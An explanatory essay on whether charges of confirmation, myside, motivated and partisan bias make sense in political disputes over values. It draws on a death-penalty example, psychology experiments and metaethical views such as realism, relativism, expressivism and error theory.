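# Does confirmation bias apply in political debate, where there may be no fact of the matter?

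## The charge of bias and the objection to it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Francis Bacon described it in 1620. The term is now common in everyday political argument, where people mostly apply it to their opponents.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are arguing about the death penalty. Ruth supports it, and mentions a study in which murders fell after a state brought executions back. Daniel, who opposes it, answers that she has picked the one study that suits her and ignored the rest, which is confirmation bias. Ruth replies that Daniel is the biased one, because he was finding fault with the study before she had finished describing it and would have praised it if murders had gone up. Daniel then says he would oppose executions even if they did prevent murders, because the state has no business killing prisoners.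 Ruth thinks murderers deserve to die whether or not executions deter anyone.

By this stage it is much less clear what Ruth and Daniel are accusing each other of getting wrong. If executions deter murder, Daniel may have missed something. But if he doesn't share Ruth's view of what murderers deserve, it is hard to say what he has missed.

Accusations like these tend to be mutual. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 American visitors to the website YourMorals.org how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats thought the average Republican substantially more biased, and Republicans thought the reverse, so at most one group can be right about which side is more biased. The visitors were not a representative sample of Americans, but few people who follow politics will find the result hard to believe.

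### Four kinds of bias

People in these disputes often use four terms as if they meant the same thing. The terms overlap a good deal, and their differences are easiest to see in examples.

Confirmation bias is the broadest of these biases because it requires only an expectation, not a political side or a stake in the answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the research, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998) describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups of people watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off background judged her abilities to be above her grade level, while those who believed that she came from a poor one judged them to be below it. The bias can even work against a person's wishes. Because hypochondriacs dread being ill, they notice every twinge that fits the diagnosis.

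Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias excludes deliberate one-sidedness. A defence lawyer who leaves out damaging evidence is doing a job, and so is a debater. Confirmation bias is the same selectivity in someone largely unaware of it, so when Daniel accuses Ruth of it, he is not accusing her of lying.

Myside bias is the term that the psychologist Keith Stanovich prefers for evaluating evidence and arguments in favour of one's own prior opinions and attitudes. Here there has to be a side, whereas the people watching the videotape had only a hunch about a child. One of the examples in Quillette's *The Bias that Divides Us*, Stanovich's essay on the subject, comes from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever anyone thinks of the conclusion. Yet when a valid argument ends with the claim that marijuana should be legal, liberals find it easier than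 conservatives to judge it correctly. When the conclusion is that no one has the right to end the life of a fetus, conservatives find it easier. (Stanovich does not think myside bias is always irrational; the trouble starts, on this view, when people judge new evidence by what they want to be true and not by what earlier evidence has taught them.)

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants, whatever one believed before. Wanting and believing usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) describes a study that tried to separate them. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Among men there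 was no such difference. This pattern suggests that the heavy consumers doubted the article because of what they stood to lose. The weak point in this inference is that it depends on men and women having started out with similar beliefs about caffeine, which they presumably did. Kunda also insists that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a case for it that looks reasonable.

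Partisan bias is judging the same information more favourably when it helps one's own political side. A person can show it without any earlier opinion on the matter. Ditto and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Cohen, who showed Democrats and Republicans identical welfare policies and varied only which party in Congress was said to support them. Both groups liked a policy better when they thought their own party supported it.

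More than one of these labels can apply to the same behaviour, as a well-known experiment on the death penalty itself shows. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment realistic but invented studies of whether it deters murder. People on both sides rated the research methods more highly when the results supported their view. Ditto and colleagues treat the experiment as a model demonstration of partisan bias. Kunda discusses it under motivated reasoning, but adds that the unwelcome study may simply have seemed less plausible to people who already believed the opposite. Nickerson treats it as a case of existing beliefs surviving mixed evidence. These are three different accounts of the participants' behaviour, and Ruth could mean any of them when she calls Daniel biased: that he sees what he expects to see, that he can't bear to be wrong, or that he is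 supporting his political side.

### From number puzzles to politics

Much of the early research used tasks in which the experimenter knew the right answer. The most famous is in the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set he told them whether it obeyed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

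One student proposed 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Every set passed, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. She had tested only sets that fit her guess, and all such sets also fit the actual rule. A set like 1, 4, 9 would have passed too, and would have shown her that her guess was too narrow.

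Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. These six tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while those whose first rule was wrong tried fewer than four. The six were also far more willing to propose sets that did not fit the ideas they were testing.

Nickerson recounts Wetherick's early objection that choosing a set of numbers does not reveal the reason for the choice. Someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "numbers going up by two", or may be trying to rule out "even numbers". Wason answered with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants clearly understood the idea of ruling out a guess but many did not. The objection still has some force, because it is risky to infer a motive from a choice, and riskier with an opponent in an argument than with a student who has written down their reasons.

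The role of the right answer in Wason's experiment is what matters most for the question of politics. Wason could tell when a student was wrong because he had made up the rule. But he faulted the students' method rather than their wrong answers, writing that most of them had "adopted a strategy which tended to preclude" finding the rule. He also remarked that in real life no authority rules on people's conclusions, and they can check them only against the evidence.

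In some other experiments, the right answer was a degree of confidence. Nickerson describes one in which Peterson and DuCharme had people draw coloured chips and estimate how likely it was that the chips came from one urn rather than another. The experimenters arranged the draws so that the first thirty favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, which left the evidence exactly balanced after all sixty. The participants still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had favoured. Their greater confidence in that urn was a mistake, even though the draws could not settle which urn the chips came from.

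Nickerson's review did much to gather such laboratory findings and apply them outside the laboratory, with sections on witch trials, medicine, courtrooms and science. Nickerson discusses politics under the heading of policy rationalization, drawing on the historian Barbara Tuchman, who argued that once a government has adopted a policy, everything it does afterwards becomes an effort to justify it. Her example was the American war in Vietnam, which she thought the government had continued for years despite plentiful signs that it was a lost cause. Nickerson conjectures that unwitting selectivity is probably especially common where matters are complex and ambiguous, as they often are in politics, so that well-informed and well-meaning people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

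Nickerson labels this a suspicion, and it concerns a particular kind of political question. Whether a war can be won is hard to know, but like which urn the chips came from, it has a factual answer. The errors in Tuchman's example are not about whether the war was just.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A factual question is about what is or will be true, such as whether executions reduce the number of murders. A value question is about what is good, right or worth preferring, such as whether murderers deserve to die. Ruth and Daniel moved from one to the other within a minute, as people often do.

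The philosopher Oliver Traldi observes in Quillette's *How We Form Our Political Beliefs with Oliver Traldi* (2024) that political beliefs are often beliefs about what people ought to do, which bring their own puzzles. He lists complexity as a separate difficulty. Complexity makes an answer hard to find, but a question about values may not have one.

A question has no fact of the matter if it has no correct answer, not even one that is impossible to discover. Nobody will ever know how many of the people hanged in England in 1650 were innocent, because the witnesses are dead and the records are poor. But there is a correct number, and someone who knew everything that happened that year could state it. If the same person were asked whether coriander tastes good, they could report who likes it and who can't stand it, and perhaps explain why. Many people would say there is nothing more to report,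 in which case the question has no fact of the matter.

"Do murderers deserve to die?" may have a factual answer, like the question about the hanged, or none, like the question about coriander. Centuries of argument don't settle which, because people would go on arguing in either case. The lack of an agreed method of proof doesn't settle it either, because the question about the hangings of 1650 also lacks one and still has an answer.

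Some people are confident that political questions, like the one about coriander, have no correct answer. In *Why people are irrational about politics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that certain political views ought, logically, to go together. A critic at Econlib (2006), an economics website, replied that this just promoted Huemer's own perspective over other people's. The critic gave the example of how much weight a defender of animal rights should give to the fact that a human being has been born, and wrote that from a neutral point of view "there is no non-arbitrary answer". If every answer is equally arbitrary, it is hard to see how someone could be irrational for giving a particular one.

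### The objection

Set out in steps, the thought behind that reply becomes an objection to the whole practice of calling political opponents biased:

1. Bias is systematic departure from a correct answer.
2. Political disputes turn on value questions.
3. Value questions have no correct answer.
4. So partisans cannot be biased about political disputes.

The word "systematic" in the first premise separates bias from plain error. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is biased, while one that reads sometimes above and sometimes below the true weight is only unreliable. Statisticians define the bias of a method of estimation as the average of its estimates minus the true value, so bias in this sense is undefined where there is no true value. *Motivated Reasoning as Bias*, a post on an online forum, applies much the same test to psychology, classing reasoning towards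 a desired conclusion as a bias because it systematically leads away from the truth. The test may not carry over so easily. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, discuss the psychologists' notion of bias separately from the statisticians'.

If the objection is right, Ruth and Daniel are each accusing the other of something that can't happen. That would be an odd result, since even a partisan who refused to read anything from the other side would not be guilty of confirmation bias. But odd results are sometimes true, and each of the three premises is something sensible people say.

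The scope of the conclusion depends on what "turn on" means in the second premise. The argument covers all of a dispute that is entirely about values, but if the dispute is also partly about facts, it covers only the part about values, and Daniel may still be biased about deterrence. Refuting a premise would show that the charge of bias makes sense in politics, but Ruth would still have to show that it is true of Daniel.

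Each premise has its doubters:

- Against premise 1, someone could say that bias is departure from a norm other than truth, such as fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, a possibility that the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* raises about the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias as systematic departure from a norm.
- Against premise 2, someone could say that a great deal of political argument is about what has happened or what a policy would do, even when the people arguing care about it because of their values.
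- Against premise 3, someone could say that at least some value questions do have correct answers, and that a person who thinks slavery was acceptable is as mistaken as a person who thinks it never existed.

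## Separating facts, values and definitions in a political dispute

If Ruth and Daniel argued about the death penalty for a whole evening, much of what they said would not be about morality. Yet the second premise, that political disputes depend on value questions, sounds especially plausible here, because few political questions look more plainly moral than whether the state may kill someone.

Whether a state that executes murderers has fewer murders than it would have had without executions is a question of fact. It is hard to answer because nobody can observe the same state over the same years both with and without executions, and because people disagree even about how to count crimes. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies did not show whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or makes no difference. One of those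 three things is still true. But if the committee read the studies correctly, anyone who felt sure of the answer because of them was too confident, whichever answer it was.

Cost is a factual matter too. Someone with the public accounts could compare the cost of a capital trial, its appeals and an execution with the cost of keeping the same prisoner for life. The number of people on death row who did not commit the crime is also a factual matter, even though, as with the hangings of 1650, nobody may ever know it exactly.

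None of these answers would settle whether murderers deserve to die, or whether human life is sacred, even a murderer's. Research might show how many murders executions prevent and how many innocent people are executed, but Ruth and Daniel would still have to decide how many prevented murders would make up for killing one innocent person.

Some of their disagreements would be about what words mean. Suppose Ruth says that their state has wrongly convicted twenty people and Daniel says sixty. Ruth may be counting only prisoners who did not commit the crime, while Daniel also counts those whose convictions a court overturned because the trial was unfair. In that case neither has misread the evidence, and they could keep citing their numbers without resolving the disagreement.

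People can also disagree about whether something is "cruel" because they define the word differently. Ruth and Daniel might agree about how long a prisoner stays conscious during a lethal injection and how much it hurts. But if Ruth uses "cruel" to mean causing more pain than the killing requires, and Daniel uses it to mean killing anyone who is helpless, he will call the injection cruel and she will not.

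A simple way to find out whether a disagreement is about a word is to stop using the word. Ruth and Daniel's dispute about numbers disappears if they describe their cases without saying "wrongly convicted", but they will probably still disagree about something if they stop saying "cruel".

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capital Punishment*, the right to life comes under retributivism, the view that punishment should give offenders what they deserve, while deterrence comes under empirical considerations. The whole dispute divides in much the same way, with some questions about words added:

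| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do executions reduce murder? | Factual | Comparisons of murder rates with and without executions, so far as anyone can make them |
| Does an execution cost more than life imprisonment? | Factual | Public accounts |
| How many people on death row did not commit the crime? | Factual | DNA tests, new confessions and reopened cases, though only in part |
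| Do murderers deserve to die? | Value | Nothing that both sides accept |
| Is it always wrong to kill a prisoner? | Value | Nothing that both sides accept |
| Which overturned convictions count as wrongful? | Definitional | An agreement about how to use the word |
| Is lethal injection cruel? | Mixed | Facts about pain, an agreement about the word and perhaps a moral judgement |

Daniel can be biased about the factual questions whatever the truth about morality. He may have read only the studies that found no deterrent effect, looked harder for mistakes in the other studies, or forgotten those studies. Each of these would be confirmation bias by the usual definition. It would be a mistake to call him biased for counting sixty wrongful convictions, although Ruth could fairly complain if he hadn't explained what he was counting.

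A defender of the second premise could reply that the factual questions matter little, since Daniel has already said he would oppose executions even if they worked. For him, the dispute is about values. But that doesn't clear him of confirmation bias, because he still has a belief about deterrence and found fault with Ruth's study before she had finished describing it. Someone else might support executions only because they believe executions save lives, and would have to give up that position if the belief turned out to be false. So whether a dispute is about values can depend on who is having it, and the quickest way to find out is to ask people whether they would change their minds if they were wrong about the facts.

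### How moral views shape beliefs about facts

In practice people seldom keep these questions as separate as the table does. In May 2015 Nebraska's legislators banned the death penalty over the governor's veto. As Liu, Wojcik and Ditto recount in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, advocates of the ban argued that the death penalty was immoral and also failed to deter crime, while the governor, Pete Ricketts, argued that it was consistent with Catholic teaching and also good for public safety.

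This is a little suspicious, because whether executions are wrong in themselves and whether they prevent murders are different questions, and there is no obvious reason for their answers to match. If people considered them separately, we would expect many to think that executions prevent murders but are wrong, or that they are just but don't prevent murders.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, looked for such mixed answers and found them uncommon. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, a magazine report on the research, describes a survey of 1,567 visitors to YourMorals.org about capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and promoting condoms in sex education. Participants rated from one to seven how wrong each practice was, and how wrong it would be even if it achieved its aims. They then answered factual questions about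 the benefits and costs of each.

On all four issues, the more strongly people thought a practice was wrong even if it worked, the less they expected it to work and the more harm they expected it to do. For example, people who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease tended to think condoms were not very good at preventing either. The same pattern appeared in an imaginary case, the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man into its path. Participants who thought pushing him was immoral also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley, and expected him to suffer more.

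A correlation like this could arise without bias if people first conclude that executions do no good and then oppose them for that reason. The survey tried to exclude this by asking about the morality of executions "even if" they worked, but participants may not have managed to set their factual beliefs aside. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they tried to change people's moral views directly. Participants stated their beliefs about capital punishment before and after reading an essay that argued it was either right in itself or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit.

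The essays changed people's factual beliefs as well as their moral views. People who read the essay arguing that executions are inherently wrong became more inclined to think that innocent people would be executed and that the death penalty would not prevent crime. Those who read the opposite essay became less inclined to think so.

This is good evidence that moral views can influence factual beliefs, because the essays gave readers no new factual information. They may have reminded readers of information they already had, as when a passage on the sanctity of life brings to mind a news story about an innocent man on death row. But a person who remembers that story only when it suits their view is recalling evidence selectively, which is part of what confirmation bias means.

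The link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger in people with strong moral convictions and in people who considered themselves well informed. It was also stronger in conservatives, but a commentary from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group, quotes Liu and Ditto as calling that difference modest and finding the link across the political spectrum. Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements but not more accurate.

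Merely thinking about moral values may shift people's factual beliefs. In *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025), 760 Americans judged how likely six factual statements were to be true, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans." About half of them had first said how far they agreed with six moral statements on the same subjects, such as "It is wrong to eat animals." The average gap between left and right was about 0.47 points on a five-point scale among those who had considered the moral statements first, compared with about 0.27 among those who had not. The result is tentative because Barron and colleagues had not specified this analysis in their preregistered plan, and two related predictions failed. Considering the moral statements did not significantly change the overall distribution of beliefs, and the effect was no greater on the topics that divided people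 most.

These findings weaken the objection considerably. People with strong moral views seem most likely to adjust their factual beliefs to match, so bias can play a part even in a dispute that is "really about values", though people who use that phrase usually mean that it doesn't. Daniel's admission that he would oppose executions anyway is therefore a reason to look more carefully at what he believes about deterrence. It doesn't show that he is biased, since a pattern across 1,567 people can hold even if many of them reason well, and Daniel was at least willing to consider that executions might deter crime.

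### Why opinions on unrelated issues go together

Huemer had a different reason for doubting that values explain political disagreement. If they did, people's opinions on two issues should go together only where the same value bears on both. But opinions go together far more widely than that. Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* lists American examples: abortion, gun control, the minimum wage, immigration, affirmative action, climate change and health care. Many people take the liberal position on all seven, and many take the conservative position on all seven, while any particular mixture is less common. Yet whether abortion should be legal has no obvious bearing on whether climate change is a major problem. Huemer calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither one's truth would be evidence for or against the other.

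Huemer argues that differences in people's ability to find the truth could explain only one cluster of opinions. Intelligent and well-informed people might be right about both abortion and affirmative action, so their opinions on the two would go together. But people who are bad at finding the truth should make scattered mistakes, and they have no reason to arrive at the opposite answer every time. Huemer concludes that irrationality is the main cause of political disagreement.

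One reply is that some hard-to-see value or outlook connects the issues after all. An Econlib article mentions two well-known candidates. The economist Thomas Sowell traces the clusters of political views to "constrained" and "unconstrained" visions, which he later called tragic and utopian. The linguist George Lakoff traces them to unconscious ideas about the family, with conservatives picturing a strict father.

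Hedden has doubts about explanations of this kind. If conservatives were united by wanting small government, they should not want it to ban abortion. If liberals were united by defending the weak, conservatives could answer that nobody is weaker than a fetus. And neither principle has much to do with whether the climate is warming. Shared values explain some of the connections, such as the one between supporting public health care and supporting public education, but leave many others unexplained.

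Shared trust is a better candidate. People can't investigate everything, so they rely on others whose judgement they respect, and if two people rely on the same source they will agree about many unrelated things. In Hedden's simple model of this, some people think for themselves, and each has a better than even chance of being right on any question. Everyone else picks one of these independent thinkers at random and copies all of that person's answers.

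Suppose 10,000 people think for themselves about seven questions, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each one. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.6⁷, or about 2.8 per cent, so about 280 people will manage it. About 187 will give any particular set of answers with one mistake, and only about 16 will get everything wrong. Independent thinkers will therefore cluster around the truth, as Huemer expects, and a second large cluster must consist of people who have copied a leader. Hedden concludes that people who find themselves in a cluster should become *more* confident that they are right about everything, since anyone who is right about everything is almost certainly in a cluster.

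That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that independent thinkers do better than chance on every question. It also requires "Should abortion be legal?" to have a right answer, so nobody who accepts the objection's third premise can use the model for questions of value. But Hedden's model shows that two opposite clusters could exist without anyone twisting the evidence. Its followers take their opinions from leaders who also do better than chance, so the followers do too.

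If Ruth notices that Daniel's opinions on crime, taxes and the climate all match his party's, she can infer that he may have got them from the party, but the match alone doesn't show that he handles evidence badly.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The argument so far depends on people being able to separate facts from values if they try. Some philosophers think certain words make this impossible. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called the ideas behind such words "thick" ethical concepts, and gave examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. Calling someone brave praises them but also describes them, and the description would be false of a person who ran away at the first sign of trouble. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate something without giving much idea of what it is like.

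"Cruel" is a thick word, as are many others in politics, such as "exploitation", "corruption" and "terrorism". If Daniel says that an execution was cruel, he is condemning it, but he could also be wrong about the facts. He may have read that the prisoner struggled for twenty minutes, when in fact the guards were struggling with a faulty door.

Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare, have held that a word like this can be separated into a description and an attitude. On this view, the description in "cruel" is something like "causes suffering deliberately or without caring", and the attitude is disapproval. Ruth and Daniel could then use evidence to settle whether the description applies, and would be left with an ordinary difference in values.

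Williams doubted that this was always possible. To use a thick word correctly in new cases, one has to understand why the people who use it care about it. Someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty, and had only a list of past examples, would have trouble working out whether public humiliation, a practical joke or leaving a dog in a hot car belonged on the list. If Williams is right, there may be no purely factual description that picks out all and only the cruel things.

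This dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for a charge of bias than one might expect. If the descriptive part of "cruel" can be separated from the evaluative part, Ruth can charge Daniel with bias about the descriptive part. If it can't, a person who fails to see that something is cruel is still partly failing to notice what is in front of them. Either way, Ruth should be able to name something that Daniel has overlooked or imagined, such as how long the prisoner was conscious. If she can say only that he uses the word and she doesn't, she has described their disagreement but hasn't found any bias in it.

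### Whether an answer reports a belief

Before accusing Daniel of a biased belief, Ruth should check that he has the belief. People often say things about politics that they don't quite think. In a survey, an answer is expressive if people give it to show support for their side rather than to report a belief.

Surveys have long found Democrats and Republicans disagreeing about plain facts. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) cite a 1988 survey question about whether unemployment had gone up or down since 1980, a period mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. It had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said that it had improved, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. The bias was reversed in 1996, after the budget deficit had shrunk enormously under the Democrat Bill Clinton, when 39 per cent of Democrats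 said that the deficit had decreased, against 25 per cent of Republicans.

Prior and colleagues suspected that some of these people knew better, or could have worked it out. They asked representative samples of Americans factual questions about the economy, with a time limit to keep them from looking up the answers. In 2004 they offered some participants a dollar for each correct answer. In 2008 they offered some participants two dollars, and told others only that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important to the research. The money and the appeal both significantly reduced the differences between the parties. They also slowed people down. The typical participant in 2008 spent 9 seconds on the introductory screen without either message, 22 with the appeal and 30 with the offer of money.

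In similar experiments, John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60 per cent (*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, 2015). When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent.

An offer of a dollar gives people no information about the unemployment rate, so those who change their answers to earn it cannot have been firmly convinced of the old ones. But they were not necessarily all cheering for their party. Prior and colleagues point out that a Democrat who doesn't know the rate might guess that it is high because a Republican is president. She more or less believes her guess, and it is biased in the ordinary sense, though she would have been more careful if something had depended on it. The results of paying for "don't know" answers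 suggest that many people, like her, had an answer ready but knew they were guessing.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) found a way to separate the answers people give to show support for their side from the answers they believe. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, during a furious public argument about the size of the crowd, they showed Americans a photograph of that crowd and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. They asked some participants which photograph had more people in it, a question that required no political knowledge and very little guesswork. About 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the photograph with fewer people, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted.

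One in seven Trump voters gave the wrong answer when asked which photograph showed the bigger crowd. It is hard to believe they couldn't see the difference, and most of them presumably recognised the photographs and answered in support of their president. The other 85 per cent answered correctly, even though the answer was unwelcome and the subject had been widely reported.

The philosopher Michael Hannon takes the idea of cheering much further and argues that a great deal of apparent political disagreement is cheering. If he is right, many charges of confirmation bias fail whether or not values are objective, because someone who is only cheering has not formed a belief, biased or otherwise. They may still be at fault in another way, such as not caring whether what they say is true.

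The experiments support a weaker claim than Hannon's. Much of the gap in Bullock's study remained when participants were paid for correct answers, and careless guessing probably accounted for some of the part that disappeared. The experiment by Barron and colleagues also counts against Hannon's claim. They told some participants that another person would see their answers before deciding whether to give money to related charities. This gave anyone using the survey to help their side more reason to exaggerate, but the gap between left and right did not widen. Barron and colleagues take this as a sign that people were trying to answer honestly. The evidence is suggestive at best, since they did not pay anyone for accuracy, and people who had just been thinking about their values may have exaggerated a little more to express support for their side, without intending to persuade anybody.

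People's actions are often better evidence of their beliefs than their survey answers. Barron and colleagues cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic which found that Republicans thought the disease less dangerous than Democrats did, and also took fewer precautions. A few may have done so to make a political point, but most people probably wouldn't risk a serious illness for that.

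## Whether value questions have correct answers, and what follows for bias

Ruth and Daniel could agree on every fact about the death penalty and on the meaning of every word, and still disagree about whether murderers deserve to die. If that question has no correct answer, the objection still rules out any charge of bias in this part of their dispute. So it matters whether the third premise, that value questions have no correct answer, is true.

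Abortion is a good test case because much of the disagreement about it seems to remain even when people agree about the facts. Suppose Daniel thinks abortion should be legal. We can ask separately whether his opinion could be mistaken, whether he could have reached it badly, and whether he could be biased. If he had decided by tossing a fair coin, he would have reached his opinion badly, even if it was correct, but without bias. If he had read ten articles defending legal abortion and none opposing it, he would have reached his opinion badly in a way that favoured one side.

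### Four views of moral judgements

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. Russ Shafer-Landau defends this view in *Moral Realism* (2003). Most realists think there is an answer to whether abortion should be legal, even if nobody can prove what it is, just as there is an answer to how many innocent people were hanged in 1650. On this view, either Daniel or Ruth is mistaken, and bias could have led that person away from the truth, as the objection's first premise requires.

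But realism doesn't make bias easy to prove. Ruth can't show that Daniel is biased by pointing out that he is wrong about abortion, since that is what they are arguing about. Even if he is wrong, he may not be biased. Dworkin (1996) argued in *Objectivity and Truth* that people are better placed to persuade others if they can show that their opponents have misunderstood the facts, reasoned badly or followed their own interests. But he wrote that without evidence of such a failing, insisting that there must be one is "empty rhetoric".

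A biased opinion can also be correct. Dworkin imagines a rich person who thinks justice requires higher taxes, then learns that all moral opinions, including this one, come from unconscious self-interest. Dworkin argues that this discovery alone is no reason to think higher taxes unjust. It does seem a good reason to recheck the arguments.

Relativists hold that moral claims can be true only relative to something, such as the principles a person or group accepts. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman compared "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Similarly, "abortion should be legal" may be true relative to Daniel's principles and false relative to Ruth's.

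Daniel could still be mistaken about what his own principles imply. If he believes it is wrong to kill anything that can feel pain, his view of abortion at a given stage should depend partly on whether a fetus can feel pain by then, and he might get this wrong because he wants a particular answer. But Ruth couldn't call him mistaken just for having different principles. As the legal philosopher Dale Smith points out, relativists can accept that people make errors in forming their beliefs, but they have to deny that people would all arrive at the same moral outlook without those errors.

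Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe anything. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that telling someone they acted wrongly in stealing money states only that they stole it, and expresses disapproval as a tone of voice would. A tone can't be true or false, so on Ayer's version of expressivism, Daniel's opinion about abortion can't be mistaken.

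In *Spreading the Word* (1984) and later work, Simon Blackburn developed a version called quasi-realism, which keeps the ordinary ways of talking about moral truth. He agrees that moral judgements express attitudes, but thinks people are entitled to call them true. In a reply to Dworkin, Blackburn (1996) says that "it is true that slavery is bad" goes no further than "slavery is bad", and that we have quite a lot of moral knowledge. He can also say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because he is condemning cruelty in that imaginary world too. Daniel can likewise say "I might be wrong about abortion", meaning roughly that his attitude might change if he knew more or thought about it with more sympathy and imagination.

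Error theorists agree with realists about what moral claims mean, but think those claims are false. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that calling something wrong means claiming that there is an objective demand not to do it, whatever anyone wants. He thought such demands would be too strange to exist, since merely recognising one would have to make a person inclined to obey it. If Mackie was right, Daniel is mistaken to say that abortion should be legal, and Ruth is equally mistaken if she says that it should be illegal, because both claims assume objective demands that don't exist.

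| View | Can "abortion should be legal" be mistaken? | Can someone reach it badly? | Can that person be biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, whatever anyone thinks | Yes | Yes, even if bias means being led away from the truth |
| Relativism | Yes, by the person's own principles | Yes | Yes, about what those principles imply |
| Expressivism (Ayer) | No | Yes | Only in how they reached it |
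| Expressivism (Blackburn) | Yes, in the ordinary sense | Yes | Yes, if something distorts their attitudes |
| Error theory | Yes, and so can the opposite claim | Yes | Only in how they reached it |

The objection depends on neither Daniel's answer nor Ruth's being more correct than the other. Ayer's and Mackie's views imply this, but relativism implies it only when the people who disagree have different principles. Realism and Blackburn's view don't imply it at all, so anyone who accepts the objection has to reject both of these well-known views of morality and part of relativism.

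Even on Ayer's view, we can criticise how people reach their moral opinions. He thought that when we argue about a moral question, we are usually trying to show that the other person has the facts wrong or has overlooked some. If Daniel had read only the ten articles that suited him, Ayer could have said that Daniel didn't know enough about what he was approving of.

Error theory, on which all value claims are false, still leaves room for bias, though it may seem odd to complain about how someone reached one falsehood and not another. Suppose a judge in 1650 has to decide which of two women is the village witch, and listens only to the evidence against the one he dislikes. He can't get the answer right, because neither woman is a witch, but he is obviously biased.

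*After Metaethics* (2023) names Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer as present-day defenders of error theory. Streumer goes further than Mackie and extends the theory to claims about what people ought to believe. If he is right, it isn't true that Daniel ought to have read both sides, or that anyone ought to weigh the evidence fairly on deterrence or on whether smoking causes cancer. This would undermine criticism of biased reasoning on every subject, not just politics.

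So Daniel could reason badly whichever of these views is true. He could ignore arguments, misread facts or apply a principle to Ruth that he doesn't apply to himself. A defender of the objection can still refuse to call these faults bias by insisting that bias has to lead away from a correct answer. But that reply relies on the first premise, not the third.

### Whether "no right answer" needs a defence

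Dworkin argued that "there's no right answer" about abortion is not a modest claim, because it needs an argument of its own. Someone who has heard both sides and can't tell which has the better arguments is entitled to say "I'm uncertain." To say that there is no right answer, they would need a reason to think that nobody could have a good reason for either side, and their own inability to decide doesn't provide one. The Econlib critic who found no "non-arbitrary answer" about the importance of being born seems to have assumed something like the opposite, that "no right answer" is the modest conclusion when nobody has proved anything.

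The difference between being uncertain about a question and believing it has no answer can affect what people do. Dworkin mentions the Catholic Church's argument that even people who are uncertain whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because it would be terrible if the fetus turned out to be one. The argument might well trouble someone who is uncertain, but it can't trouble someone who is convinced the question has no answer, because on that view the fetus can't turn out to be a person.

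Dworkin accepted that some questions of value have no answer. He thought Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but he did not think either Picasso or Beethoven was the greater genius. His reason, which one can dispute, came from a view about art. He held that an artist's achievement is a response to a particular tradition, so only rough comparisons are possible between traditions.

People who think moral questions have no answers often point to how much people disagree about them, as Mackie did. Dworkin replied that disagreement is a reason for doubt only in some subjects. If millions of people said they had seen unicorns but described them very differently, we would doubt them all, because real unicorns would have caused more similar reports. But hardly anyone thinks that moral facts cause moral opinions in this way. Philosophers disagree even more than other people disagree about morality,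 yet we don't conclude that every philosophical theory is false, which would include the theory that moral questions have no answers.

Dworkin also claimed, more ambitiously, that any reason for denying that abortion has a right answer must itself be a moral reason. Three people might disagree about an abortion after a doctor has diagnosed a serious abnormality, with one thinking it forbidden, another required, and the third optional. A fourth might say they are all mistaken because there are no moral facts. But anyone who believes this has to think it a mistake to demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds. The person who called it optional thinks so too, so the sceptic has also taken a position in the moral argument.

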